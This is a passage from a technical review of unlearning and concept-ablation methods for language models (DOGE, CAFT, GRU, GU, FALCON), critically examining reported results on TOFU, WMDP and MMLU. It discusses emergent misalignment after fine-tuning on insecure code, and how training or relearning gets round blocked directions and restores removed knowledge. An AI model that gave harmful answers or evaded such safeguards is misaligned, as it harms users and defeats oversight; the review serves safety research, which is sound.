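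The tests of $p_r$ raise further doubts about the mechanism. Wen and colleagues varied it up to 1 and found that higher values consistently raised the probability of both forget and retain answers. ROUGE first fell and then rose, while the truth ratio declined slightly. If the retain-side edit helps by protecting the forgetting along $u$, using it more often should lower forget probability. The sweep is also hard to reconcile with the ablation, which removes the retain-side edit by setting $p_r = 0$. Forget probability was 51.5 in the ablation and 30.4 at $p_r = 0.5$, and the sweep implies an even lower value at 0.2. It would therefore have to fall steeply between 0 and 0.2 and then rise. Variation between runs could also explain this, but Wen and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars to help settle the question.

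### Results on hazardous knowledge

Wen and colleagues also tested DOGE on the cybersecurity questions of WMDP, after one epoch of unlearning. They left out direct preference optimisation because this data has no preference pairs.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity accuracy | MMLU | Points lost on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 46.0 | 63.8 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 24.6 | 58.8 | 5.0 |
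| Gradient difference | 25.3 | 60.2 | 3.6 |
| DOGE | 24.9 | 61.6 | 2.2 |
| RMU | 25.2 | 61.3 | 2.5 |
| NPO | 29.7 | 63.2 | 0.6 |

Every method except NPO reached the level of guessing. WMDP has about 2,000 questions, which gives each score a standard error of around one point, so the differences among these four methods are too small to matter. Because their forgetting is nearly equal, their MMLU scores are easier to compare than the TOFU results. DOGE lost 2.2 points on MMLU, gradient ascent 5.0 and gradient difference 3.6. MMLU has about 14,000 questions and a standard error of about 0.4 points, so sampling error in the questions alone would not explain DOGE's advantage over gradient ascent, though it could explain its 0.3-point lead over RMU.

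This is DOGE's strongest result against gradient ascent. It supports the claim that DOGE can bring a model down to chance on WMDP with less loss of general knowledge, at least in one run on one model. It doesn't show that a meaningful direction is necessary, because RMU achieves almost the same scores with a random vector. NPO is hard to rank from a single checkpoint, because it had lost only 0.6 points on MMLU and longer training might have lowered its WMDP accuracy with an MMLU loss similar to DOGE's. Wen and colleagues give no separate scores for computer security, the MMLU subject closest to the forget set, where RMU and CUT did most of their damage.

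The paper also doesn't identify the forget and retain texts for this experiment. If DOGE's forget set contained the WMDP questions, which are meant only for testing, a score at chance would be much weaker evidence, because it would not show that the model had forgotten the rest of the subject.

### Forget quality and privacy leakage

Wen and colleagues report forget quality in an appendix. It is a p-value, and successful forgetting requires a value above 0.05. Direct preference optimisation has the highest value, $8.1\times10^{-7}$, which is too small by a factor of about 60,000. DOGE has $4.6\times10^{-7}$, although they describe its forget quality as the best. Gradient difference has $2.6\times10^{-7}$ and gradient ascent has $2.4\times10^{-7}$.

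A factor of two between p-values this small means very little. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative curves of two models' truth ratios. With 200 questions per model, the gap changes in steps of half a percentage point, and one can calculate it from the p-value. The gap was 37.5 points before unlearning, 28 after gradient difference, 27.5 after DOGE and 27 after direct preference optimisation. Gradient ascent's p-value corresponds to slightly more than 28 points. DOGE is ahead of gradient difference by a single step, which one question can cause. A model would need a gap of 13.5 points or less to pass the 0.05 threshold.

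The average truth ratio on the forget set shows no sign of success either. It rose from 47.9 before unlearning to 52.0 after DOGE, while the retrained model scored 39.2. Every baseline also moved the score further from the retrained value. Wen and colleagues are also inconsistent about this score, treating a higher value on the forget set as better in their text but marking a lower one as better with the arrow in their table.

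In another appendix, titled as a test of robustness to jailbreaking, Wen and colleagues report PrivLeak. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, but PrivLeak doesn't involve one. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, designed it as their benchmark's privacy score, the one on which LUNAR barely differed from the original model. An attack called Min-K% Prob scores each text by the probabilities the model gives to its least likely tokens. The AUC then measures how well these scores separate the forget set from held-out text that the model never saw, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. PrivLeak is

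$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}},$$

usually given as a percentage. A large negative value indicates that the model has not unlearned enough.

DOGE scored −84.26, gradient ascent −84.21 and gradient difference −84.50. The direction made no difference on this measure. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% Prob can vary widely with the choice of examples, so the small gaps between methods mean little. Wen and colleagues also describe comparing the forget set with the retain set instead of held-out text. A retrained model has seen the retain set but not the forget set, so its AUC should be far from 0.5, and the usual interpretation of PrivLeak may not apply. If it does, all six methods left the forget examples easy to detect.

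### Baselines and running time

Some of the baselines may not match the published methods. The paper gives the NPO loss as $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the unwanted answer, without the frozen reference model in the published loss. Yet Wen and colleagues attribute NPO's weak forgetting to a term in its loss that keeps the model close to the original. Their NPO run had a final forget quality of $6.9\times10^{-9}$, whereas *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that NPO forgets successfully on TOFU at all three sizes of forget set.

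The formula given for RMU is further from the original. It minimises how much perturbing the weights changes the model's activations, which would make the model more stable without unlearning anything. RMU nonetheless reduced WMDP accuracy to chance in these experiments, so the code probably uses a different loss from the one in the appendix. Readers can't treat the tables as a ranking of the published methods without knowing which loss each baseline used.

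The TOFU runs on two A800 GPUs took 386 seconds with gradient ascent, 489 with gradient difference, 512 with DOGE, 564 with RMU, 658 with NPO and 706 with direct preference optimisation. DOGE spends 126 of its 512 seconds finding the direction, which it does only once, however long it trains. The remaining 386 seconds of training match gradient ascent's time exactly. This is surprising because DOGE also has to process retain examples, which should make its training at least as slow as gradient difference. Still, a developer would have little reason to reject DOGE because of its running time.

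### Whether the forgetting would last

Wen and colleagues report no relearning test, so it is unknown how much of the forgotten knowledge would return after further fine-tuning. Other work suggests that DOGE may be vulnerable to relearning. Sondej and colleagues found, on other models, that difference-of-means directions align closely with components that forget and retain text share. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* argues that fine-tuning on similar data easily reverses changes to such dominant components, because they carry regularities common to many examples. If DOGE's $u$ is such a direction, doubling the push along it would put more of the unlearning where an attacker can most easily undo it. Selecting unusual forget examples might make $u$ more specific than an ordinary difference of means, but Wen and colleagues did not measure how much of the retain set's variance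 lies along it.

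## Removing a direction during fine-tuning: CAFT

DOGE projects a direction out of the residual stream on retain examples while the model trains. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) does the same on every training example, but to keep the model from learning to use a concept. It doesn't remove existing knowledge, and the model uses the blocked direction again as soon as training ends. CAFT is relevant to unlearning because researchers have tested how its projection affects training, and how training circumvents it, much more closely than Wen and colleagues tested DOGE.

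kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, designed the method for fine-tuning that teaches a model more than its developer wants. Their main example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on code with security flaws goes on to give harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. A developer who notices this can add training data with better answers. CAFT is meant for cases where such data isn't available.

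### How researchers find and choose the directions

CAFT's first way of finding directions starts with an ordinary fine-tuning run. For each token $t$, the researchers subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, which gives $h_{\text{ft}}(t) - h_0(t)$. They then compute the principal components of these differences. The components therefore describe what fine-tuning changed rather than what varies most in the text.

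The second way uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits each activation into many features, of which only a few are active at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k z_k d_k .$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$, and $d_k$ is its direction.

People then decide which directions to remove. For a principal component, they read the passages with the highest and lowest projections onto it. For a feature, they read the passages that activate it most. In the insecure-code experiment, kh4dien and colleagues chose directions that responded to text about illegal activities, violence or secrets. They used only the training data and the fine-tuned model's replies to generic chat prompts. Automated interpretation saved time but led to worse choices than human interpretation.

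The chosen directions need not be orthogonal, so let the columns of $U$ be an orthonormal basis for their span. Training starts again from the original model with $P = I - UU^{\top}$ applied to the activations. After training, the model runs without $P$.

### The insecure-code experiment

CAFT with principal components reduced misaligned answers 18-fold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and 6-fold on Mistral-Small-24B. Using sparse autoencoder features also reduced them, but by less. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* reports a rounded figure of tenfold, with no loss of performance on the training distribution.

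In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results for how well CAFT preserves the intended skill, which in this case is writing vulnerable code. After ordinary fine-tuning of a 32B coding model, misalignment is 4.0% and the share of vulnerable code is 93.9%. The corresponding figures for CAFT are 0.5% and 84.8% with principal components, and 2.4% and 87.3% with autoencoder features. They ran the ordinary fine-tuning themselves but seem to have copied the CAFT figures from the original CAFT paper, so a difference in set-up could explain part of the gap.

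CAFT models might be less misaligned only because they learn less from insecure code. To check this, kh4dien and colleagues compared them with models trained on fewer examples, and found that CAFT models were much less misaligned at the same vulnerability score. Removing directions chosen by reading also reduced misalignment more than removing random or top-ranked components or features.

Two later studies give figures for projections along random directions. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, removed a single difference-of-means direction (misaligned minus aligned answers) while training on insecure code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained on bad advice and used directions taken from the model before any fine-tuning. To find them, he ran the model on the same response after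 a prompt describing a reckless speaker and after one describing a cautious speaker, then took the differences.

| Study and model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random directions removed | Chosen directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake and Eberstadt, Qwen2.5-32B | 4.75% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Nadaf, Qwen2.5-14B | 27.7% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

Removing random directions had almost no effect. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing a random direction barely changes the activations, as in Dang and colleagues' experiments. Nadaf matched the number of directions but not their share of the residual stream. The random components in the CAFT experiment are a harder control because fine-tuning moves activations along them.

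How much CAFT interfered with learning the fine-tuning task depended on the task. Drake and Eberstadt's model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of coherent code answers, compared with 10.4% for the random control, though they ran only one seed per condition. In Nadaf's experiment, adherence to the bad advice the model was trained to give fell from 0.902 to 0. Bad advice is itself a kind of misaligned answer, so a model that can't use the concept may be unable to learn the task. Nadaf also notes that he took both results from the same alignment score, which makes the drop partly automatic.

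### A misleading cue in every training example

CAFT can also stop a model from relying on a cue that predicts the right answer only in the training data. In one task, the model must choose the pronoun that fits a sentence grammatically. Throughout the training data, the correct pronoun also matches a correlation between gender and profession, which the test reverses. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model followed the correlation instead of the grammar. When kh4dien and colleagues removed directions related to gender and profession during fine-tuning, accuracy on the reversed test improved. Across this task and another with paired questions, accuracy rose from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. Autoencoder features worked better than principal components here, the opposite of the result on insecure code.

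CAFT failed when the researchers couldn't isolate the concept. One of the paired-question tasks required the model to tell a question about subject-verb agreement from one about pronouns, and the researchers found no features that separated the two well.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) provides a control that random directions can't. The researchers blocked equal numbers of two kinds of autoencoder features while fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, a model for medical text. Blocking features related to artifacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking features related to mortality made them worse. Since the numbers were equal, the features' content must account for the difference.

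### Separating the activations from the gradients

CAFT's projection changes both what later layers receive and the gradient that reaches earlier layers. Casademunt, one of the method's developers, tested the two changes separately after a reader suggested that only the change to later layers' input might matter. One variant subtracts the component but treats it as a constant when computing gradients, so the gradient passes through unfiltered. The other leaves the activations unchanged and projects only the gradient. The variants are as follows, where $\tilde h$ is what later layers receive and $\tilde g$ is the gradient with respect to it.

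| Variant | Activation $\tilde h$ | Gradient passed back | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAFT | $Ph$ | $P\tilde g$ | Less misaligned | Less misaligned |
| Subtract the component, let gradients through | $Ph$ | $\tilde g$ | Slightly worse than CAFT | No better than ordinary fine-tuning |
| Project only the gradient | $h$ | $P\tilde g$ | Did not work | Most of CAFT's effect |

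The two models were Qwen and Mistral, with directions from principal components. Neither effect alone explains CAFT on both.

To find out why, Casademunt tried adding a fixed vector to the activations during training, based on the average component along the CAFT directions. Adding the negative of this average reduced misalignment in the first model, while adding the average itself reduced it in the second. She had to scale the vector up by a factor of three to five to get close to CAFT's full effect.

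Her tentative explanation is that removing the component pushes the first model towards misalignment and the second away from it. A push towards misalignment can help through an effect called preventative steering. If the added vector already supplies the trait that the training data rewards, the weights don't need to learn it, so the trait disappears when the vector is removed.

The equations suggest what goes wrong in the second model when gradients pass through the subtraction. Suppose the loss would fall if the activation had a larger component along a blocked direction $u$. The gradient pushes earlier layers to increase that component, but the subtraction removes it before it can lower the loss. The component therefore keeps growing during training, and all of it appears at deployment. CAFT avoids this because its gradient has no component along $u$.

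Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while steering its activations away from the misalignment direction. This raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three seeds, while steering with random vectors of the same length gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%. Unlike projection, steering with a fixed vector lets the component along the direction vary and passes the gradient through. But the result fits the same account, in which training compensates for what the intervention removes.

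### How training gets round the block

Casademunt describes two ways a model can still become misaligned when only the gradient is projected. Training can make later layers read more from the blocked direction, or it can use other directions with a similar effect.

The gradient of a weight matrix is an outer product of the output gradient and the input activation $h$. If $h$ has a component along $u$, a matrix that reads the residual stream can therefore learn to respond more strongly to $u$, even if earlier layers write no more of it than before. The full projection sets $h\cdot u = 0$, so the response stays the same.

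That guarantee doesn't quite hold with LoRA, the less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning that Nadaf used, and that Drake and Eberstadt used on insecure code. LoRA learns an update $\Delta W = BA$ from two small matrices, and $A$ normally starts with random entries. The projection keeps gradients from changing $Au$, but $Au$ doesn't start at zero, so training $B$ still changes the response to $u$. This change is probably small. Ju and colleagues' null-space method for unlearning avoids it by building the projection into the update.

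In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on incorrect financial advice and penalised increases in misalignment along 20 autoencoder features in layer 20. The penalty discourages these increases but, unlike a projection, leaves the features available to the model. After one epoch, the strongest penalty had reduced misaligned answers from 40% to 2.8%, although 12% of answers were incoherent. With more epochs, misalignment gradually returned.

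Misalignment still returned when the researchers froze every layer after layer 20, so the evasion didn't require changes to later layers. It disappeared when they took a model in which it had returned and replaced the layer-20 activation with the original model's at each generated token. A new search found other features in layer 20 that could steer the model towards misalignment, and penalising these along with the original 20 features kept misalignment lower. In this experiment, training mostly used other directions at or before the blocked layer.

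Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw a similar return of misalignment when they filtered weight gradients with a labelled difference-of-means direction. It rose from 0.6% after one epoch to 3.3% after two. The model was still learning the task during the second epoch, with vulnerable code rising from 78.8% to 93.6%, so the low misalignment after one epoch is partly due to unfinished training.

Misalignment did not return with their own method, GRASP. It first fine-tunes the model normally and takes the leading singular vectors $u$ and $v$ of each matrix's update. It then starts again and removes the component along $uv^{\top}$ from each weight gradient. Misalignment was 0.0% after two and three epochs, and the rate of vulnerable code was 92.3% after three. The filter removes only one dimension per matrix, the one that ordinary fine-tuning changed most.

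Filtering weight gradients had no effect in Nadaf's runs, where 26.6% of answers were misaligned with the filter and 26.7% without it. He trained only two kinds of matrix in these runs, so they aren't directly comparable to his activation experiment. The source of the directions may also explain why his result differs from GRASP's. Casademunt notes that filtering gradients requires knowing which subspaces fine-tuning will change. GRASP measures this in a trial run, whereas Nadaf extracted his directions before any training.

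### Consequences for forgetting along one direction

Applying CAFT's projection to forget examples during gradient ascent would work badly as an unlearning method. If $u$ carries the knowledge to be removed, ascent would raise the loss of a model that runs without $u$, and neighbouring matrices would get no gradient involving $u$. Training would therefore leave the path through $u$ intact, and it would be active again at deployment. Because a forward projection protects a direction from the update, it should be applied to directions the model should keep, or on retain examples, as in DOGE.

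Even there, the protection covers only one direction. Training on a retain set that omits the forgotten facts creates little pressure to relearn them in other directions, but fine-tuning the model to recover them does create that pressure, and it is done without any projection. The cases where misalignment returned after one or two epochs suggest that the model can then use other directions.

Existing knowledge may also depend on a direction less than new learning does. When Nadaf removed his subspace during training, misalignment never formed. When he removed it from the activations of an already misaligned model, the rate of misaligned answers fell by only 36%, with a confidence interval of 17% to 52%. Unlearning is closer to the second case, because the model already has the knowledge when unlearning starts. These experiments concern a broad tendency to give harmful answers, and the reduction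 could be quite different for a single fact.

Removing more directions, or recomputing them during training, should help. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses a two-layer linear model in which training can get around an exact projection only by restoring the concept elsewhere, and considers recomputing the projection during training to counter this. A similar precaution for unlearning is to recompute the forget direction after the model appears to have forgotten, and check whether the new direction still encodes the answers.

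## Projecting the forget gradient away from retain gradients: GRU, GU and FALCON

Gradient Rectified Unlearning (GRU), Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning (GU) and FALCON compute a direction from the gradient of the retain loss instead of from activations, and use it to remove the part of each forget update that would raise the retain loss.

### The projection from continual learning

The projection comes from A-GEM, a continual-learning method that simplifies Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM). GEM stores examples from each task the model has learned. *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning* (2019) explains that GEM adjusts every new gradient so that it forms a right or acute angle with the gradient of each earlier task. This requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) replaces these constraints with the single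 constraint that the average loss on the stored examples must not rise. A-GEM estimates the gradient of this average from one random batch and can then correct the step with a single inner product.

For unlearning, let $g_u$ be the gradient of the loss that training minimises (for gradient ascent, minus the forget loss) and $g_r$ the gradient of the retain loss. A step of $-\eta g_u$ changes the retain loss by about $-\eta\, g_u\cdot g_r$, so it does harm when the inner product is negative. The projection applies only in that case. In this notation it gives

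$$\tilde g_u = g_u - \frac{g_u\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r ,$$

which is the closest vector to $g_u$ that does not conflict with $g_r$.

Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, its retain loss is $\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$, and its weights are at $(1,0)$. The retain gradient there is $(1,0)$. If the unlearning gradient is $(-3,-4)$, the inner product is $-3$, and the projection leaves $(0,-4)$. The full step adds $\eta(3,4)$ to the weights, and the projected step adds $\eta(0,4)$.

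| Step size $\eta$ | Rise in retain loss, full step | Rise in retain loss, projected step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.0008 |
| 0.1 | 0.425 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 15.5 | 8 |

The points with equal retain loss form a circle, and the projected step follows its tangent. The tangent stays close to the circle near the starting point, but a longer step ends well outside it, where the retain loss is higher. The loss rises by exactly $8\eta^2$, so a step ten times longer raises it a hundred times as much. At $(0,0)$, where the retain loss is lowest, the retain gradient is zero, so the projection removes nothing even though every step raises the retain loss. A model that already fits its retain set well is close to this situation.

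### GRU

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, apply the projection to language models. They compute one gradient on a forget batch and one on a retain batch, and correct the first only if the two conflict. To reduce noise, they replace the retain gradient with a moving average,

$$\bar g_r^{(t)} = (1-\gamma)\,\bar g_r^{(t-1)} + \gamma\, g_r^{(t)} .$$

The paper's usual setting for TOFU, $\gamma=0.8$, gives the newest batch 80% of the weight, which reduces noise about as much as averaging 1.5 batches. An optional last step limits the length of the corrected gradient.

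Researchers can add GRU to any unlearning loss. The table shows how it changes the results of gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU. Forget quality appears to be reported as a natural logarithm, judging by the spacing of the values, so a model passes the 0.05 threshold if it scores above −3.0. Utility before unlearning was 0.63 for Llama-2-7B-chat and 0.52 for Phi-1.5.

| Model and share of authors | Method | Log forget quality, without → with GRU | Utility, without → with GRU |
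|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 5% | Gradient ascent | −16.9 → −3.5 | 0.00 → 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, 5% | NPO | −10.9 → −10.0 | 0.49 → 0.54 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10% | Gradient ascent | −14.4 → −12.2 | 0.00 → 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10% | NPO | −8.7 → −2.5 | 0.29 → 0.46 |
| Phi-1.5, 5% | Gradient ascent | −28.1 → −5.1 | 0.00 → 0.36 |
| Phi-1.5, 5% | NPO | −11.9 → −0.9 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| Phi-1.5, 10% | Gradient ascent | −28.6 → −11.4 | 0.00 → 0.25 |
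| Phi-1.5, 10% | NPO | −15.8 → −3.2 | 0.33 → 0.37 |

GRU improved both measures in every row. It kept gradient ascent from destroying the model, but gradient ascent with GRU still never passed the threshold. GRU took NPO past the threshold in two of four settings.

GRU uses retain data and plain gradient ascent doesn't, so the fairer comparison is with gradient difference, which adds a retain loss. In all four settings, gradient ascent with GRU had better forget quality than gradient difference but lower utility. On Llama-2-7B with 5% of the authors, for example, gradient ascent with GRU had a log forget quality of −3.5 and a utility of 0.52, while gradient difference had −13.5 and 0.55. Adding GRU to gradient difference improved both measures in all four settings, and with 10% of the authors it raised Llama's utility from 0.39 to 0.54.

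Wang and colleagues also tested gradient ascent with clipping but no projection, to see whether smaller gradients alone would help. Utility was still zero. But they trained with AdamW, which rescales gradients and so undoes much of the clipping. Stopping gradient ascent earlier or lowering its learning rate would be a better control.

GRU protected much less on the other two benchmarks, where most of the harm remained even though its constraint rules out first-order harm at every step. Wang and colleagues ran 20 steps of unlearning on Zephyr-7B. Its MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 24.7% with gradient ascent and to 28.5% with gradient ascent plus GRU. For NPO, the scores were 30.3% without GRU and 37.0% with it. All four models scored near chance on the biology questions of WMDP. Li and colleagues' RMU models did too, or nearly so, but lost almost nothing on MMLU. On MUSE, the score for retained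 knowledge fell from 69.4 to 0 with either gradient ascent or NPO. With GRU, it fell to 6.7 for gradient ascent and 9.6 for NPO.

The paper's theorems don't explain the good results either. One proves that GRU converges, but assumes that the unlearning loss has a lower bound, which gradient ascent's loss lacks. The other states that a step with GRU leaves a retain loss no higher than a step without it. It assumes that the retain loss has a curvature $\ell$ no greater than its smoothness constant $M$, and also that

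$$\ell \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g_u-g_r\rVert^2}{\lVert g_u+g_r\rVert^2}\,M .$$

Whenever the gradients conflict, this fraction is greater than 1 (it is 1.6 in the two-weight example), so $\ell$ would have to be both larger than $M$ and no larger than $M$. The theorem therefore applies only when GRU makes no correction. The support for GRU comes from the first-order argument and the experiments.

### GU

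The average retain loss can stay the same while the loss rises on some examples and falls on others. To protect each example separately, *Geometric-Disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines $T_r$ as the subspace spanned by the loss gradients of all the individual retain examples, and uses only the part of the forget gradient that is orthogonal to $T_r$.

They prove that an update leaves the loss on every set of retain examples unchanged to first order if and only if it is orthogonal to $T_r$. An update orthogonal to every retain example's gradient is also orthogonal to any sum of those gradients. Conversely, the condition must hold for sets of one example, so the update must be orthogonal to each gradient. They also prove that, among all updates of a given length that meet this condition, the projected forget gradient lowers the unlearning loss fastest.

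These results assume that the losses are differentiable, that $T_r$ includes every retain example, and that the geometry used to measure angles stays fixed during the step. To say anything about a step of real size, Zhou and colleagues also need smoothness, meaning that the retain gradient changes by at most $M$ times the distance moved. Writing $P_\perp g_u$ for the orthogonal part, a step of size $\rho$ then satisfies

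$$L_R(\theta+\Delta\theta) \;\le\; L_R(\theta) + \frac{M}{2}\,\rho^2\,\lVert P_\perp g_u\rVert^2 .$$

In the two-weight example $M=1$ and the projected gradient has length 4, so the bound allows a rise of $8\rho^2$, exactly the rise in the table. If training also takes a step down the retain gradient with weight $\beta$, the retain loss is certain to fall provided that

$$\rho < \frac{2\beta\lVert g_r\rVert^2}{M\left(\lVert P_\perp g_u\rVert^2+\beta^2\lVert g_r\rVert^2\right)} .$$

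For $\beta=1$, the limit in the example is 0.118. This limit shrinks towards zero as the retain gradient does, so the guarantee covers smaller steps as the model fits its retain set better.

The paper's algorithm follows its theory only loosely. It keeps only a few basis directions for each weight matrix and builds them from batch gradients rather than from single examples. It projects only the gradients of the last few transformer blocks, the final normalisation and the output layer, so any other weights being trained are unprotected. The basis comes from the gradient of a loss that measures how far the model's predictions on retain text have moved from the original model's. At the first step they haven't moved, so this gradient is zero and gives no direction to protect.

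The algorithm can also add back part of the discarded component. It keeps the parts in which the forget and retain gradients have opposite signs. Because training subtracts the gradient, these parts raise the retain loss, and GRU removes them, but Zhou and colleagues say they lower it. In the two-weight example, the entries along the first coordinate are −3 and 1. With the default cap of half the length of the orthogonal part, GU would keep a component of length 2, and the step would raise the retain loss by $2\eta$ to first order. Zhou and colleagues note elsewhere that such a rule may lose their guarantee. The code may use the correct sign, but the proofs don't cover the algorithm as printed.

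On TOFU, they add GU to eight unlearning losses, including gradient difference and NPO but not gradient ascent alone. They report extraction strength, which measures how easily the model can reproduce the original answers and should be high for retained authors and low for forgotten ones. The table gives results for forgetting 5% of the authors, on Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Method | Extraction, retained authors | Extraction, forgotten authors | Utility |
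|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Before unlearning | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 1B | Gradient difference, without → with GU | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.52 → 0.53 |
| 1B | NPO, without → with GU | 0.13 → 0.12 | 0.07 → 0.06 | 0.44 → 0.46 |
| 1B | SimNPO, without → with GU | 0.49 → 0.53 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.57 → 0.58 |
| 8B | Before unlearning | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| 8B | Gradient difference, without → with GU | 0.29 → 0.46 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.59 → 0.63 |
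| 8B | NPO, without → with GU | 0.21 → 0.26 | 0.06 → 0.07 | 0.58 → 0.62 |

Adding GU to gradient difference restored the 8B model's utility to its starting value. But the model still lost half of its ability to reproduce the answers about retained authors, even though GU derives its protected directions from that text.

GU improved extraction on retained authors in 66 of the 72 combinations of model, forget set and loss, and improved utility in 62. It improved forgetting in 38 but worsened it in 21, and it worsened a privacy score in 23. No measure got worse in 29 combinations (40%). Zhou and colleagues call the improvement consistent, which fairly describes retention but not forgetting.

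Some of the retention GU gained on WMDP came from forgetting less. With a reweighted form of gradient ascent called WGA, GU raised Zephyr-7B's MMLU score from 25.5% to 55.0%, but accuracy on the cybersecurity questions also rose from 24.6% to 38.2%, more than two-thirds of the way back to the original 44.5%. With gradient difference, GU raised MMLU from 47.7% to 49.4% without weakening forgetting, as cybersecurity accuracy went from 24.2% to 23.8%. On the books part of MUSE, gradient difference alone reduced the retained score to zero, and adding GU did not raise it.

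The experiments don't include GRU. Both papers report cybersecurity accuracy and MMLU for Zephyr-7B, but their baselines differ too much for a comparison of the two methods. Gradient difference alone left MMLU at 25.9% in Wang and colleagues' runs and at 47.7% in Zhou and colleagues'. The papers also use different models on TOFU and MUSE. These results don't show whether a subspace protects more than a single direction.

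### FALCON

In *FALCON*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) combine the projection with a loss on activations. They train only the layer where activations on forget and retain text have the least mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one set of values from another. This was usually an early layer in the models they tested.

For each forget example they then use a contrastive loss, which pulls an activation towards one vector and away from others. Let $S^+$ be the cosine similarity between the model's current activation and a target vector, and let $S^-_j$ be its similarity to activations from a frozen copy of the original model. The loss is

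$$L = -\log\frac{e^{S^+/\tau}}{e^{S^+/\tau}+\sum_j e^{S^-_j/\tau}} ,$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The target is a random vector with the main directions of the activations wholly or partly removed. RMU also uses a random target, but its target vector is long, whereas FALCON's loss ignores length and depends only on direction. A retain loss keeps activations on other text aligned with the frozen copy's. When the two losses conflict, FALCON projects the forget gradient with the A-GEM formula, then adds the retain gradient.

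| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 63.7 | 43.8 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | LLMU, based on gradient ascent | 36.3 | 40.5 | 50.3 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 34.5 | 28.9 | 57.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | FALCON | 26.7 | 25.3 | 57.4 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | Original | 65.4 | 42.6 | 61.8 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | LLMU, based on gradient ascent | 56.2 | 39.9 | 57.5 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | RMU | 50.8 | 33.5 | 59.6 |
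| Yi-6B-Chat | FALCON | 27.7 | 25.3 | 60.3 |

FALCON reduced accuracy to chance on both subjects and lowered the MMLU score by less than two points. Hu and colleagues tuned every method to preserve general ability first, which may partly explain why RMU removed little of the targeted knowledge from Yi.

Their ablations on Yi-6B-Chat credit the contrastive loss with the forgetting and the projection with some of the retention.

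| Version | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Full FALCON | 27.5 | 60.3 |
| Squared error instead of the contrastive loss | 50.7 | 61.4 |
| No gradient projection | 27.4 | 58.4 |
| Plain random target | 27.6 | 57.6 |

Removing the projection lowered the MMLU score by 1.9 points and made no difference to forgetting. The effect may be small because the choice of layer had already prevented most conflicts. On Mistral-7B, Hu and colleagues found that the forget and retain gradients were nearly orthogonal in the layer with the least mutual information and often conflicted in the layer with the most.

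A squared-error loss can work despite this result, since RMU uses one. The problem may be the length of FALCON's target, which is a unit vector. If the squared-error version kept that length, it pulled activations to a point near zero, and Chen and colleagues had found with SRMU that a zero target causes almost no forgetting.

### What a retain batch leaves out

All three methods compute the retain gradient from a small sample of what the model should keep. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) notes about A-GEM that protecting the average over the sampled examples doesn't necessarily protect each one. Suppose two retain examples have the gradients $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$. Their average is $(1,0)$, as in the two-weight example, so the projected step is again $\eta(0,4)$. This step raises the first example's loss by $8\eta$ and lowers the second's by the same amount. GU's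 subspace is meant to prevent this, but the problem returns if its basis is built from averaged gradients.

Most retain examples are never used in the calculation. Forgetting 5% of the TOFU authors leaves 3,800 questions to retain. Five epochs over the 200 forget questions in batches of 32 take about 35 steps, so with retain batches of the same size, GRU would use at most 1,120 of the 3,800.

Averaging over more batches reduces the noise, but it also includes gradients computed at earlier weights. In GRU's tests, these older gradients did more harm than the noise. With gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, utility fell from 0.58 at $\gamma=0.8$ to 0.45 at $\gamma=0.01$, which averages over the whole run. The same change lowered NPO's utility from 0.52 to 0.47.

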